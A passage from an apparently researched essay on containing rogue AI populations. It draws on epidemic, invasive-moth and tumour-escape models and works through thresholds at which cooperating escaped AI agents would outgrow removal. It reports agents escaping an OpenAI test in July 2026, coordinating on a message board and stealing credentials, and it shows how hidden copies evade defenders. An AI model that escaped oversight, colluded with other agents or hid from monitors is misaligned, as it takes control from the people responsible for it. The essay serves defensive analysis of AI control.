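The left side is the chance that the line dies out, and the right side is the chance that none of the offspring founds a lasting line. When $s$ is small, the solution is close to $2s$, so a newcomer with a 5% advantage has only about a 10% chance of establishing itself.

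Chance extinction protects the majority mainly from footholds that grow slowly. If each copy leaves two copies on average, a line started by one copy survives about 80% of the time. Fifty separate copies with a 5% advantage would almost certainly leave at least one surviving line if their fates were independent. But copies of one AI system might share a bank account, a hosting company or a flaw, so one discovery could remove them all. Uneven success also lowers the odds, because the approximation becomes $2s$ divided by the variance in the number of offspring, which is about 1 in Haldane's case. If most copies earned nothing and a few earned a fortune, the variance might be 10, and the chance that a single copy with a 5% advantage starts a surviving line would fall from 10% to 1%.

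### Why a cluster can invade

In 1981 Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton showed that a group can sometimes invade where an individual cannot. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their example, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. After each round there is a 90% chance that the same pair will play again.

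A world of permanent defectors is stable against a lone player of *tit for tat*, who cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. The newcomer loses the first round against every partner and averages 9 points per partner, while the defectors average 10 with one another. But two tit-for-tat players average 30 together. If a fraction $p$ of a newcomer's games are with its own kind, it outscores the residents when

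$$30p + 9(1-p) > 10$$

This requires $p$ to exceed 1/21, or slightly less than 5%. The newcomers can be a tiny part of the population, as long as they deal with one another often enough. A message board like the one OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 could easily raise $p$ above 5% while the agents were very rare.

Axelrod and Hamilton also showed that a cluster of defectors cannot invade an established population of reciprocating players who are likely enough to meet again, because defectors gain little from one another. This is somewhat reassuring for the aligned majority, since rogue agents that cheated each other would have the same handicap.

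### The spongy moth

A species whose members do better in larger numbers can have a critical size even without enemies. This is called the Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver lived longer in a group than alone. *Oscillations and pattern formation in a slow-fast prey-predator system* (2021) explains that a strong Allee effect creates a critical size, while a weak one only slows a small population's growth. Common causes include difficulty finding mates and the loss of cooperative defence.

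The United States uses a strong Allee effect against the spongy moth (formerly the gypsy moth), whose caterpillars eat the leaves of more than 300 kinds of tree and shrub. The moth escaped from an amateur entomologist's yard near Boston in 1868 or 1869, and neighbours first reported damage about 12 years later. Females of the American population attract males by scent and cannot fly, so where moths are scarce, many females never mate and the colony dies out.

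Since 2000 a programme called Slow the Spread has looked for new colonies ahead of the moth's advancing front. Aircraft spread artificial scent over many of them, which stops males from following the real trails. This raises the density a colony needs to grow, so a colony that was above the old threshold can be below the new one and die out without anyone having to kill every moth. *Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations* (2015) suggests that raising the threshold could be a better strategy against some invaders than trying to kill them.

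Coleman and Liebhold (2023) report in *Slow the Spread* that the front advanced by an average of 2.6 kilometres a year under the programme, 87% slower than its historical rate. The goal was a 60% reduction. The USDA Forest Service's website gives a similar figure, 83%. But *Quantifying Spatio-Temporal Variation of Invasion Spread* (2015), which used the dates when counties came under quarantine, found a reduction of only 43%, from 25.8 kilometres a year in 1966–2000 to 14.6 afterwards. County records are coarser than trap counts, and this estimate covers only part of the programme's history.

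All three figures compare the programme with earlier decades rather than with an untreated region. The moth's speed had changed before the programme existed, falling from 11.4 kilometres a year in 1900–1915 to 5.0 over the next fifty years. Hot summers also seem to have slowed or stopped it at the southwestern edge of its range. The programme probably slowed the moth, but it is hard to say by how much.

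Local results are consistent with this. In one North Carolina county, trappers caught 2,656 male moths in 2024 and 637 after treatment in 2025, according to N.C. Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *NCDA&CS expects to treat spongy (gypsy) moth infestations in seven N.C. counties* (2026). In a county not treated in 2025, the catch rose from 437 to 850. The counties differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. The state uses scent alone only for lighter infestations, because males find females anyway where moths are numerous. For heavier infestations, it has to use helicopters to spray bacteria that kill the caterpillars.

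The programme needs few resources because most small colonies die out on their own. It detects about 730 possible new colonies a year and recommends treatment for 13% of them. Treatment covers about 0.8% of the zone ahead of the front each year, and the whole programme costs about $11 million. Finding the colonies takes roughly half the budget. When funding fell in 2012, managers widened the trap spacing from two kilometres to three and began to miss new colonies. Two years later they restored the two-kilometre spacing in the half of the zone nearest the front.

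The nearest equivalent of artificial scent against AI agents might be filling their shared channels with false messages, so that they could no longer find or trust one another. Some of the agents in July 2026 had already begun to sign their messages, which would make this harder.

### Predators that can eat only so much

A threshold can also arise because the defenders have limited capacity. Small mammals help keep sparse spongy moth populations low, but Coleman and Liebhold note that they have little effect on dense ones. A mouse already eating as fast as it can does not eat more when more caterpillars appear.

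Ecologists describe this with a simple formula. Let $P$ predators each find any given prey animal at rate $a$ while searching, and let each catch take a time $h$ to handle. Together they eat $aPN/(1+ahN)$ of $N$ prey per month. If the prey would otherwise grow at rate $g$, the two balance at

$$N^* = \frac{P}{hg} - \frac{1}{ah}$$

The prey population shrinks when it is below $N^*$ and grows when it is above. The first term is the most that the predators can eat per month divided by the prey's growth rate, which is the size at which a foothold escapes under capacity-limited containment. The second term lowers that size because predators must also spend time searching.

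With ten predators that can each eat at most 20 prey a month ($h=0.05$), a search rate $a$ of 0.1 and a prey growth rate of 0.5, the critical size is 200. Ignoring search time would give 400. Doubling the number of predators raises the critical size to 600. With five predators or fewer, there is no critical size, and the prey can grow from any starting number. A majority could therefore have enough capacity to remove a small foothold's rogue servers and still lose to it because it finds them too slowly.

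### A critical size for cooperating agents

Crawley and Tanaka, researchers at Harvard, combine the two kinds of biology. In their model, larger groups of AI agents are better at breaking into computers and adding more agents. The model does not require larger groups to be better at resisting removal. An agent counts as a member of the group only if it is active and can help to add others, so a copy of the weights on a stolen disk does not count. Members can be new copies, other AI models running on hijacked machines, or existing agents that the group has recruited.

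During each interval of length $\tau$, the $N$ members make one joint attempt to gain access to more computers. It succeeds with probability $p(N)$, and a success adds $\kappa$ new members for each existing one. The population also loses a fraction $\mu$ of its members in every interval, as accounts expire and defenders shut agents down. On average, it changes at the rate

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt} = N\left[\kappa\,p(N)-\mu\right]$$

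The AI population grows when $p(N)$, each agent's chance of success in a population of $N$, exceeds $\mu/\kappa$, the ratio of losses to gains. If the agents worked separately, this chance would be the same at any $N$, so either populations of every size would grow or none would. When agents cooperate, $p(N)$ rises with $N$, which creates a critical size above which the population grows.

To estimate how it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each increase in depth solves the same fraction of the remaining cases, and that $N$ agents can do $N$ times as much useful searching as one. The chance of failure then falls as

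$$1-p(N) = (1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the success rate that testers measured with $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ agents, and $\beta$ is the *collaboration gain*. Setting $p(N)$ equal to the critical success rate $p_{\mathrm{crit}}=\mu/\kappa$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\mathrm{crit}} = N_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

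In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The critical success rate is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical size is therefore

$$16\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{1/0.035} = 16\times 1.125^{28.6} \approx 463$$

The laboratory would see the population shrink, but a population of more than 463 of the same agents would grow, even though no individual agent had become more capable.

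Each doubling of the population raises the success rate by only about two percentage points, so small changes in other factors can greatly change the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the last three rows of the table, and the other rows follow from their formula.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| none | 463 |
| collaboration gain of 0.025 | about 1,780 |
| collaboration gain of 0.069 | about 88 |
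| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | about 90 |
| losses a quarter higher | about 2,900 |
| losses half as high again | about 21,000 |
| agents duplicate some of one another's work | 1,714 |
| a shared bottleneck limits useful work | 550 |
| crowding makes large groups less effective | grows only between 761 and 2,610 |

Removing agents one and a half times as fast helps defenders by raising the critical size about 45-fold, whereas when a foothold grew at a constant rate, a tenfold increase in mobilisation gave the majority only 3.3 more doublings in which to respond. However, a modest improvement in the agents lowers the critical size by a factor of five, so an estimate made for one AI model could be badly wrong for the next.

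### How well the assumptions hold

The collaboration gain is the least certain number. Crawley and Tanaka checked it against results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, the gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much effort the model put into reasoning. Each estimate rests on three data points, and none of the agents was trying to add members to a group. In another experiment, success at reproducing software kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but that task also differed from adding members to a group.

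OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, more than twenty times the critical size in the example. Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how their abilities change. These environments would need to be better isolated than the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

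The model holds the loss fraction $\mu$ constant, but a larger group is probably easier to notice, and a little extra detection would cancel the benefits of cooperation. If a successful attempt doubles the population ($\kappa=1$) and each doubling raises losses by slightly more than two percentage points per interval, the agents in the example never reach a size at which they can grow. Defenders with limited capacity would have the opposite effect, because they remove a smaller fraction of the population as it grows.

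A more important assumption is that gains are proportional to size. This makes sense if one break-in lets every member start new agents. It makes less sense if a break-in yields a fixed gain, such as an account that can run 100 agents. Suppose each success adds 100 agents and the population loses a fifth of its members per interval. On average, a group of 16 then gains 10 and loses about 3, while a group of 463 gains 20 and loses about 93. Both move towards a stable size of about 74, so the small population grows and the large one shrinks, the reverse of the original result. The July attackers stole many credentials but could not turn them into more computing power, which is closer to a fixed gain, or to none.

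Crawley and Tanaka also leave out scarcity, though they acknowledge that $\kappa$ would change with $N$ if computers, credentials or recruits ran short. The July message board grew fastest when it was smallest and showed no sign of a critical size, although recruiting agents that OpenAI was already running is much easier than capturing new hardware.

The equation describes the average population, which can behave very differently from a typical one because all members share the same attempt and succeed or fail together. With $\kappa=1$ and losses of a fifth, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. At the critical size, one attempt in five succeeds. One success and four failures leave a population 26% smaller, but the average stays constant because a few lucky populations grow enough to offset the decline in most others. For a typical population to grow,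 the success rate must exceed about 27.5%, which in the example takes about 7,800 agents rather than 463. The gap is much smaller if gains and losses come in small steps. If both are a tenth as large, a typical population needs about 615 agents to grow.

### Fresh escapes

A population below its critical size dies out only if nothing replenishes it. Storms sometimes blow male spongy moths into newly colonised areas, and people carry egg masses there on vehicles. These arrivals can bring a failing colony above its critical size.

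Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, shows that new arrivals can also sustain a population of unauthorised AI agents when every existing line is dying out. Let $U_t$ be the expected number of such agents in generation $t$, let each leave $b$ successors on average, with $b$ below 1, and let $F$ new ones escape in each generation. Then

$$U_{t+1} = bU_t + F$$

If each agent leaves an average of $b$ successors, with $b<1$, and $F$ more agents escape per generation, the population settles at $F/(1-b)$. With $b=0.8$ and $F=10$, about 50 agents will be at large indefinitely. Leakage prevents elimination in much the same way in Johnston's model of AI labour.

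If escaped agents come from a growing authorised population, the escaped population eventually grows at the same rate. For example, suppose the authorised population grows by 10% a generation and each authorised agent produces an average of 0.0001 escaped agents per generation. With $b$ still at 0.8, new escapes alone keep the escaped population alive, and it eventually grows by 10% a generation too, but its size relative to the authorised population levels off at about 0.03%.

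Escapes are more dangerous when the agents cooperate. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, again with $\kappa=1$, a population below the critical size never has a net loss of more than about five agents per interval, because larger groups come closer to replacing their losses. If four new agents escape in each interval, the average population levels off at just under 80. If ten escape, it passes the critical size of 463 in a little over 70 intervals and then grows without further escapes.

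## Covid-19 in early 2020 and the cost of a late response

The spongy moth programme works because its staff find new colonies while they are small. In early 2020 rich countries' governments had far more resources and knew that a dangerous virus was spreading, but they let it double many times before they acted. A virus cannot deliberately hide, as a rogue AI could, so the delays of 2020 are probably a low estimate of how late a majority might respond to a rogue AI.

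### From the first cases to lockdown

On 12 March 2020 the UK had 590 reported cases of Covid-19 and 10 deaths, according to evidence that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The deaths were a better guide to the true number of infections. If about 1% of infected people die, roughly three weeks after infection, 10 deaths imply about 1,000 infections three weeks earlier. If infections doubled every four days, there would have been nearly 40,000 by 12 March, more than 60 times the reported cases.

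Officials were also using the wrong doubling time. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the government, later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the doubling time had been between 3.7 and 4.2 days in mid-March. Minutes quoted on the blog julesandjames (2023) show that the government's advisers had considered five to seven days a reasonable assumption. They first mentioned three days on 20 March, as the low end of a range for intensive-care patients. Over three weeks, infections grow 11-fold if they double every six days and 38-fold if they double every four.

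The UK government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The US federal government issued distancing advice in mid-March, nearly eight weeks after the country's first reported case on 20 January. Popular Science reports that every state adopted at least one distancing measure between 10 and 25 March.

A lockdown is a form of proportional containment, because it reduces everyone's contacts and so works against a large outbreak as well as a small one. Starting late led to many deaths, but the first wave could still be stopped. Contact tracing is much cheaper, but by March there were far too many cases to trace. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. A majority that found a rogue AI late might likewise have to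 shut down whole networks, when a few weeks earlier it could have deleted particular copies.

### What a week would have changed

Suppose an outbreak doubles every $d$ days until the response begins, and then follows the same course whatever its size. Starting the response $D$ days earlier reduces the total number of infections by the fraction

$$1-2^{-D/d}$$

With a doubling time of four days, acting a week earlier prevents about 70% of infections.

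*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) used reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how fast the virus had spread in each US county, then simulated the epidemic with the same fall in transmission at an earlier date. In the preprint, acting a week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths (95% interval 46% to 62%), according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). The Week's *Researchers estimate earlier lockdowns could have prevented tens of thousands* gives the number of deaths prevented by acting a week earlier as about 36,000, and reports that acting from 1 March would have prevented 83% of deaths.

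*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* made similar estimates for England. It found that acting a week earlier would have led to 74% fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths, and could have shortened the full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on a different model, which Ferguson's colleagues at Imperial had fitted to regional data on care homes and the wider community. That model estimated the reduction in first-wave deaths in England at 48%, or about 23,000. The last column of the table shows the doubling time at which the simple formula would give the same reduction.

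| What was reduced | How much earlier | Reduction | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US infections | one week | 62% | 5.0 days |
| US deaths | one week | 55% | 6.1 days |
| US deaths | about two weeks | 83% | 5.5 days |
| English confirmed cases | one week | 74% | 3.6 days |
| English confirmed cases | two weeks | 93% | 3.6 days |
| English deaths (Imperial model) | one week | 48% | 7.4 days |

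The simple formula reproduces most of these results, so the studies are not really independent evidence that early action works. They assume that the same measures would have reduced transmission just as much a week earlier, but people might have complied less when fewer had died. According to a Johns Hopkins review, the US preprint also treated all distancing measures as one package, and its results apply mainly to dense cities.

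Comparisons between places that acted at different times show smaller effects. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order shifted the peak in cases and deaths by only about a day, though the effect was much stronger in places that acted late. Even one extra day adds about 19% to the outbreak when infections double every four days.

### The dispute over the 23,000 deaths

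The Inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling had "established" the 48% reduction. *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026), from the UK's statistics regulator, objected that this word overstated the certainty of the result. Humpherson had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 figure was not the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. The Inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definitive, but that the finding about timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard.

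Other critics rejected the estimate itself. GB News reports that two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, called it speculative modelling presented as settled fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3% on average. That average includes lockdowns imposed at many stages of an epidemic, so it is weak evidence about the effect of introducing both kinds of measure earlier during rapid growth.

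A better reason for doubt is that deaths had peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025). If people died about three weeks after infection, new infections had probably peaked around 20 March, before the lockdown but after the voluntary measures. In that case, much of the benefit of acting a week earlier would have come from the voluntary measures. The estimate would still support an earlier response, but perhaps a less drastic one.

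### Exponential growth bias

People tend to expect a quantity to grow in a straight line even when it is doubling repeatedly, an error known as *exponential growth bias*. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* gives the example of algae that double every day and cover a pond after 60 days. The algae cover half the pond on day 59, but less than 1% of it on day 53, with a week left.

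In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers by intuition. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports that later experiments found the same bias in people who were good at mathematics and in people paid to be accurate. Those who understood exponential growth least were often the most confident.

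Lammers and colleagues tested the bias in three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Conservatives showed the bias more strongly than liberals.

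The other two studies tried to correct this misperception of exponential growth. In one, some participants first read a short warning that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. They recognised the growth better than the control group and were more supportive of social distancing ($p = 0.019$). In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Participants who first estimated the total at four intermediate dates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who made a single guess. They also supported distancing more ($p = 0.024$). These $p$-values are moderate evidence that support rose, but they don't measure the size of the increase.

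A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that a brief explanation could reduce the bias and increase support for distancing. Most earlier attempts to correct the bias with instructions had failed. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learned more easily in 2020 because the threat was personal and constantly in the news, neither of which would be true of a hidden AI foothold.

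People can support strong measures without understanding exponential growth. *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing* reports a 2020 survey of German students in which 39% badly underestimated an example of exponential growth, yet most respondents favoured distancing. Clear advice from trusted people may be enough to win support.

### Why health authorities contained SARS

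The governments that responded late to Covid-19 had seen a related virus beaten in 2003. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread internationally and killed at least 800 people, but health workers stopped it mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, showed why this worked. Let $R_0$ be the reproduction number without countermeasures, and $\theta$ the fraction of transmission that happens before symptoms or without any. If health workers isolate a fraction $\varepsilon$ of patients as soon as symptoms appear, each case infects on average

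$$R_0(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\theta)$$

others. With perfect isolation this is just $R_0\theta$, so the outbreak shrinks only if $\theta < 1/R_0$. In other words, each patient must infect fewer than one person, on average, before showing symptoms.

For SARS, Fraser and colleagues put $R_0$ between 2 and 4. They put $\theta$ below 11%, because patients were most infectious five to ten days after falling ill. Even with an $R_0$ of 4 and a $\theta$ of 11%, perfect isolation would have brought the reproduction number down to 0.44. With an $R_0$ of 3 and a $\theta$ of 10%, isolating 75% of patients would have been just enough to bring it below 1.

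Covid-19 was much harder to contain this way. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* gives early German figures of 0.41 new infections and 0.12 recoveries per infected person per day, which implies an $R_0$ of about 3.4. At that $R_0$, isolating sick people could work only if less than 29% of transmission came from people without symptoms, and most estimates for Covid-19 were higher. Fraser and colleagues had put this share at 30–50% for influenza and predicted that a pandemic strain would be hard to control even with 90% isolation and contact tracing. A faster response in 2020 would have saved lives, but it might not have contained the virus without general distancing or mass testing.

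The same condition applies to a rogue AI. Suppose each copy would start ten others during its life. Removing copies at their first warning sign works only if fewer than a tenth of the new ones start before that sign appears. Delay raises $\theta$, because it also counts every copy started between the warning sign and the removal. A two-day delay might not matter against agents that copy themselves monthly, but it would bring $\theta$ close to 1 for a worm that doubles every hour.

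An AI system that spreads quietly for a long time before doing anything visible would resemble HIV. Fraser and colleagues put $\theta$, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, above 80% for HIV, and concluded that isolation and contact tracing could have done little to control its early spread. They did not model backward tracing, which finds the person who infected a known patient. Investigators could trace a rogue AI in a similar way, using payment records and server logs.

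### Misperception, missing tests or fear of a false alarm

Whitty thought that many people in March 2020 could not grasp how quickly small numbers would become very large ones, but the specialists understood it. In January, an epidemiologist who had consulted Ferguson and another expert warned Scotland's chief medical officer of an unprecedented emergency. The epidemiologist told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he received a polite reply saying everything was under control. The government's advisers also expected exponential growth, but their estimate of the doubling time was too long.

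The lack of tests probably explains more of the delay up to mid-March. The Inquiry found that limited testing and weak surveillance hid the spread of the virus, and that misleading assurances from the health department made matters worse. Caution about evidence added to the delay. Ferguson said the advisory groups were sometimes slow to confirm important estimates because they wanted comparable results from several independent teams. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that waiting to learn more about a disease can be worthwhile, but that an epidemic growing as fast as early Covid-19 leaves effectively no time to do so.

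A lack of tests cannot explain the later delays. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, yet the lockdown began ten days later. In the autumn, governments had many more tests and the experience of one wave, but they were late again. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and it acted on 23 October. England could have imposed a short lockdown in late September or early October, but waited until 5 November. Governments most likely delayed because the harm from restrictions was immediate and visible, while the benefit of preventing a disaster was not.

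Officials who act early also risk blame if the danger fades. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 10 October 2023* (2023), a witness who had worked on earlier crises said that critics had later faulted the government for buying too much medicine. The staff who let OpenAI's test continue after the alert of 27 June may have reasoned similarly, since stopping it would have had an obvious downside.

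False alarms matter less when an early response causes little disruption. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated outbreaks that began with a laboratory accident. When $R_0$ was below 1.5, the response usually succeeded, and most failures were outbreaks that nobody detected. The typical contained outbreak had three infections and required tracing only two cases, though the plan closed most schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. Suppose a late response costs a thousand times as much as an early one, and the early one always works. Acting on every alarm is then worthwhile even if only one in 500 is real. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts makes sense for the same reason, because pausing a test causes little disruption.

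## Tumours that escape the immune system

Immune cells patrol the body all the time, so an attack on a tumour doesn't have to wait for an order the way the lockdowns of 2020 did. *T‐Cell Immunity and Lung Cancer* (2026) quotes an estimate that thousands of malignant cells arise in a person every day and that immune cells normally destroy them. Some cancers still escape, occasionally after decades. They show that containment that starts early and never stops can still fail if it misses some of its targets.

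The leading account of how tumours escape the immune system is *cancer immunoediting*, which Gavin Dunn, Lloyd Old, Robert Schreiber and their colleagues developed in the early 2000s. Schreiber, Old and Smyth's *Cancer Immunoediting* (2011) divides it into three phases. In *elimination*, immune cells destroy an early tumour. In *equilibrium*, they stop a surviving tumour from growing but can't get rid of it. In *escape*, the tumour grows despite them. Some tumours skip a phase, and equilibrium may last for the rest of a person's life.

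### How immune cells recognise a tumour

Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, held by molecules called HLA in humans. White blood cells called T cells inspect these fragments. Cancer mutations alter some proteins, so a tumour cell may display fragments that no healthy cell has. A T cell that recognises such a fragment can kill the cell.

Each person inherits up to six versions of the main HLA molecules, three from each parent, and each version holds different fragments. A tumour cell that loses one version stops displaying the fragments that only that version could hold. T cells can then no longer detect the mutations in those fragments, even though the tumour cell still carries them.

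### Mice without working immunity

The idea that immunity prevents cancer became popular in the 1950s and lost favour in the 1970s, when mice lacking most of their T cells got no more tumours than normal mice. Shankaran and colleagues, in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001), repeated the test with mice that had no working T cells at all, and no working B cells (the cells that make antibodies). After an injection of a cancer-causing chemical, 58% of these mice developed tumours, compared with 19% of normal mice, according to Washington University's *Four Key Findings*. Without the chemical, all 12 immune-deficient mice had tumours after 15 months, and half of those tumours were cancerous. Two of 11 normal mice had tumours, neither of them cancerous.

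Immunity often fails even in healthy animals. *The impact of regulatory T cells on carcinogen-induced sarcogenesis* describes a separate experiment with the same chemical, in which 70% of normal mice had tumours by day 200. Every mouse that lacked interferon gamma, a signalling protein that helps immune cells find tumours, had a tumour by day 160.

When tumours from the 2001 study were then transplanted into healthy mice, those from normal mice kept growing, but the healthy mice rejected eight of the 20 from immune-deficient mice. (Schreiber's later review gives the proportion as half.) Tumours that had developed without an immune system had never been under pressure to avoid one, so many were easy to recognise. In normal mice, immune cells had already removed the recognisable tumour cells and left the others to multiply.

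A further test supported this explanation. Some of the tumours from normal mice had low levels of TAP1, a protein that cells need in order to display fragments. When the researchers restored TAP1, healthy mice rejected these aggressive tumours, while immune-deficient mice did not. The tumours had therefore grown because immune cells could not detect them.

### Tumours held in check

In 2007 the laboratories of Schreiber and Mark Smyth showed that immunity can also keep a tumour from growing. They gave mice a low dose of the same chemical and set aside the 15–20% that quickly developed tumours. The remaining mice looked healthy, but about half had small lumps containing tumour cells near the injection site (Winstead, *Immune System Fights Cancer to a Draw*). After 200 days, the researchers gave some of these mice antibodies that removed their T cells and blocked interferon gamma. Tumours grew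 in about half of the treated mice but in only a few of the untreated ones (Wylie, 2008, *Editing cancer with the immune system*). Some tumours still grew when the researchers waited up to 400 days before giving the antibodies.

These were probably old tumours rather than new ones. *Lessons from Cancer Immunoediting in Cutaneous Melanoma* notes that the same antibodies had no effect in mice that already lacked T cells. The tumours that grew after the treatment were also easy for a healthy immune system to recognise, whereas those that escaped on their own had become harder to recognise.

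A second experiment gave weaker support. Smyth's team used mice prone to cancer because they had only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. After 750 days, the team removed immunity in some of the mice that were still free of tumours. Autopsies later found tumours in six of the 25 treated mice and one of the 26 others, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. *Sleepyhead, deadly awakening* (2025) describes mouse studies of lymphoma and melanoma in which removing one type of T cell also ended dormancy sooner.

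Equilibrium is puzzling if containment is proportional to the foothold's size, because the foothold would then hold steady only if its growth and removal rates happened to match. A lasting balance requires either that a larger share of the tumour's cells be removed as it grows, or that the cells have almost stopped dividing. The cells in the mice's lumps did divide slowly. According to Washington University's *Immune system can drive cancers into dormant state*, immunity both slowed their division and killed some of them, but not fast enough to shrink the tumour.

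### Melanomas passed on with donated organs

Human evidence comes from two people who received kidneys from the same donor and both developed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Doctors had treated the donor for melanoma 16 years before her death and considered her cured. Her immune system had apparently contained the remaining cancer cells, but the recipients' immune systems could not, because both patients were taking drugs that suppress immunity to prevent kidney rejection.

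*Melanoma in Organ Transplant Recipients* cites a review of 17 organ donors who had had melanoma. Their organs went to 44 people, of whom 35 developed melanoma and 24 died of it. That rate is misleadingly high, because doctors publish such cases only when a recipient falls ill, and overall, transplants rarely transmit cancer. In the reported cases, melanoma appeared between three months and three years after the operation.

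Immunity may not be the only reason these cells stayed dormant. *Molecular and Immune Mechanisms Governing Cancer Metastasis* (2026) lists two other causes of dormancy: cells can stop dividing on their own, and tumours can lack a blood supply. Chen, Olszanski and Farma (2012), in *Donor Transmission of Melanoma Following Renal Transplant*, report that some recipients had lasting recoveries after surgeons removed the kidney and doctors stopped the immunosuppressive drugs. This fits the immune explanation, but removing the kidney also removed much of the cancer.

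The immune system also contains some cancers much better than others. Kidney transplant recipients get melanoma two to ten times as often as other people, but Schreiber and colleagues found no reports of increased breast, prostate, ovarian, brain or testicular cancer among transplant patients.

### How lung tumours hide

Many human lung tumours have lost part of the machinery that displays them to T cells. In *Allele-Specific HLA Loss and Immune Escape in Lung Cancer Evolution* (2017), McGranahan, Rosenthal and colleagues examined 90 early-stage tumours and found that 36 (40%) had lost HLA genes inherited from one parent. The figure was 61% for squamous cell carcinomas and 29% for adenocarcinomas, the two main types in the study.

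Tumours often lose DNA by chance, but three findings suggest that these losses helped them. Small deletions hit the HLA genes more often than chance would explain. In four tumours, separate branches had independently lost the same versions. Among the recently mutated fragments, more fitted the lost versions than the remaining ones. Of the 1,220 mutations in one tumour that should have produced recognisable fragments, 92% had fragments that fitted a lost version.

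In most of the tumours with HLA loss, only some of the cells had it, so the loss probably happened late. A sample from one part of the tumour could have missed it. Of another 37 patients whose cancer had spread to the brain, seven had the loss only in the brain tumour and one had it only in the original lung tumour. This suggests that cells with HLA loss spread more successfully, but the numbers are small ($p = 0.08$).

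Tumours can also keep their HLA genes but use them less. Puttick, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *MHC Hammer reveals genetic and non-genetic HLA disruption in cancer evolution*, found reduced HLA activity in 61% of lung adenocarcinomas and 76% of squamous cell carcinomas. Lung cancer may be unusual, since *Cytokeratin-positive interstitial reticulum cell tumor with HLA loss of heterozygosity* (2026) cites a figure of about 17% for HLA gene loss across all cancers. Other tumours release chemicals that suppress T cells, or they attract immune cells that restrain them.

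### What selection does to a foothold

If defenders remove easily detected copies of a rogue AI more readily than hidden ones, the hidden copies can spread even as the total falls at first. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies, of which ten are hidden. Every copy makes one more each month, and defenders then remove 60% of the visible copies but only 10% of the hidden ones. The visible population shrinks by 20% each month, while the hidden one grows by 80%.

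| Month | Total copies | Hidden share | Copies removed that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | – |
| 2 | 666 | 5% | 954 |
| 4 | 510 | 21% | 620 |
| 6 | 600 | 57% | 427 |
| 8 | 1,268 | 87% | 372 |
| 10 | 3,677 | 97% | 556 |

The foothold shrinks for four months, then grows again. But the number of copies the defenders find keeps falling until month eight, when the foothold is already larger than when they started. Defenders who judged their progress by the number of removals would notice the problem too late. Deliberate evasion has a similar effect on observed misbehaviour in Johnston's model of AI labour, but here the number found falls even if no copy tries to hide.

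If no copy is hidden at first, the foothold must wait for one to appear. Let $N$ be the size of a stable population, $r$ the number of changes each member undergoes per month, and $u$ the chance that a change makes it hard to detect. The average wait in months is

$$\frac{1}{Nru}$$

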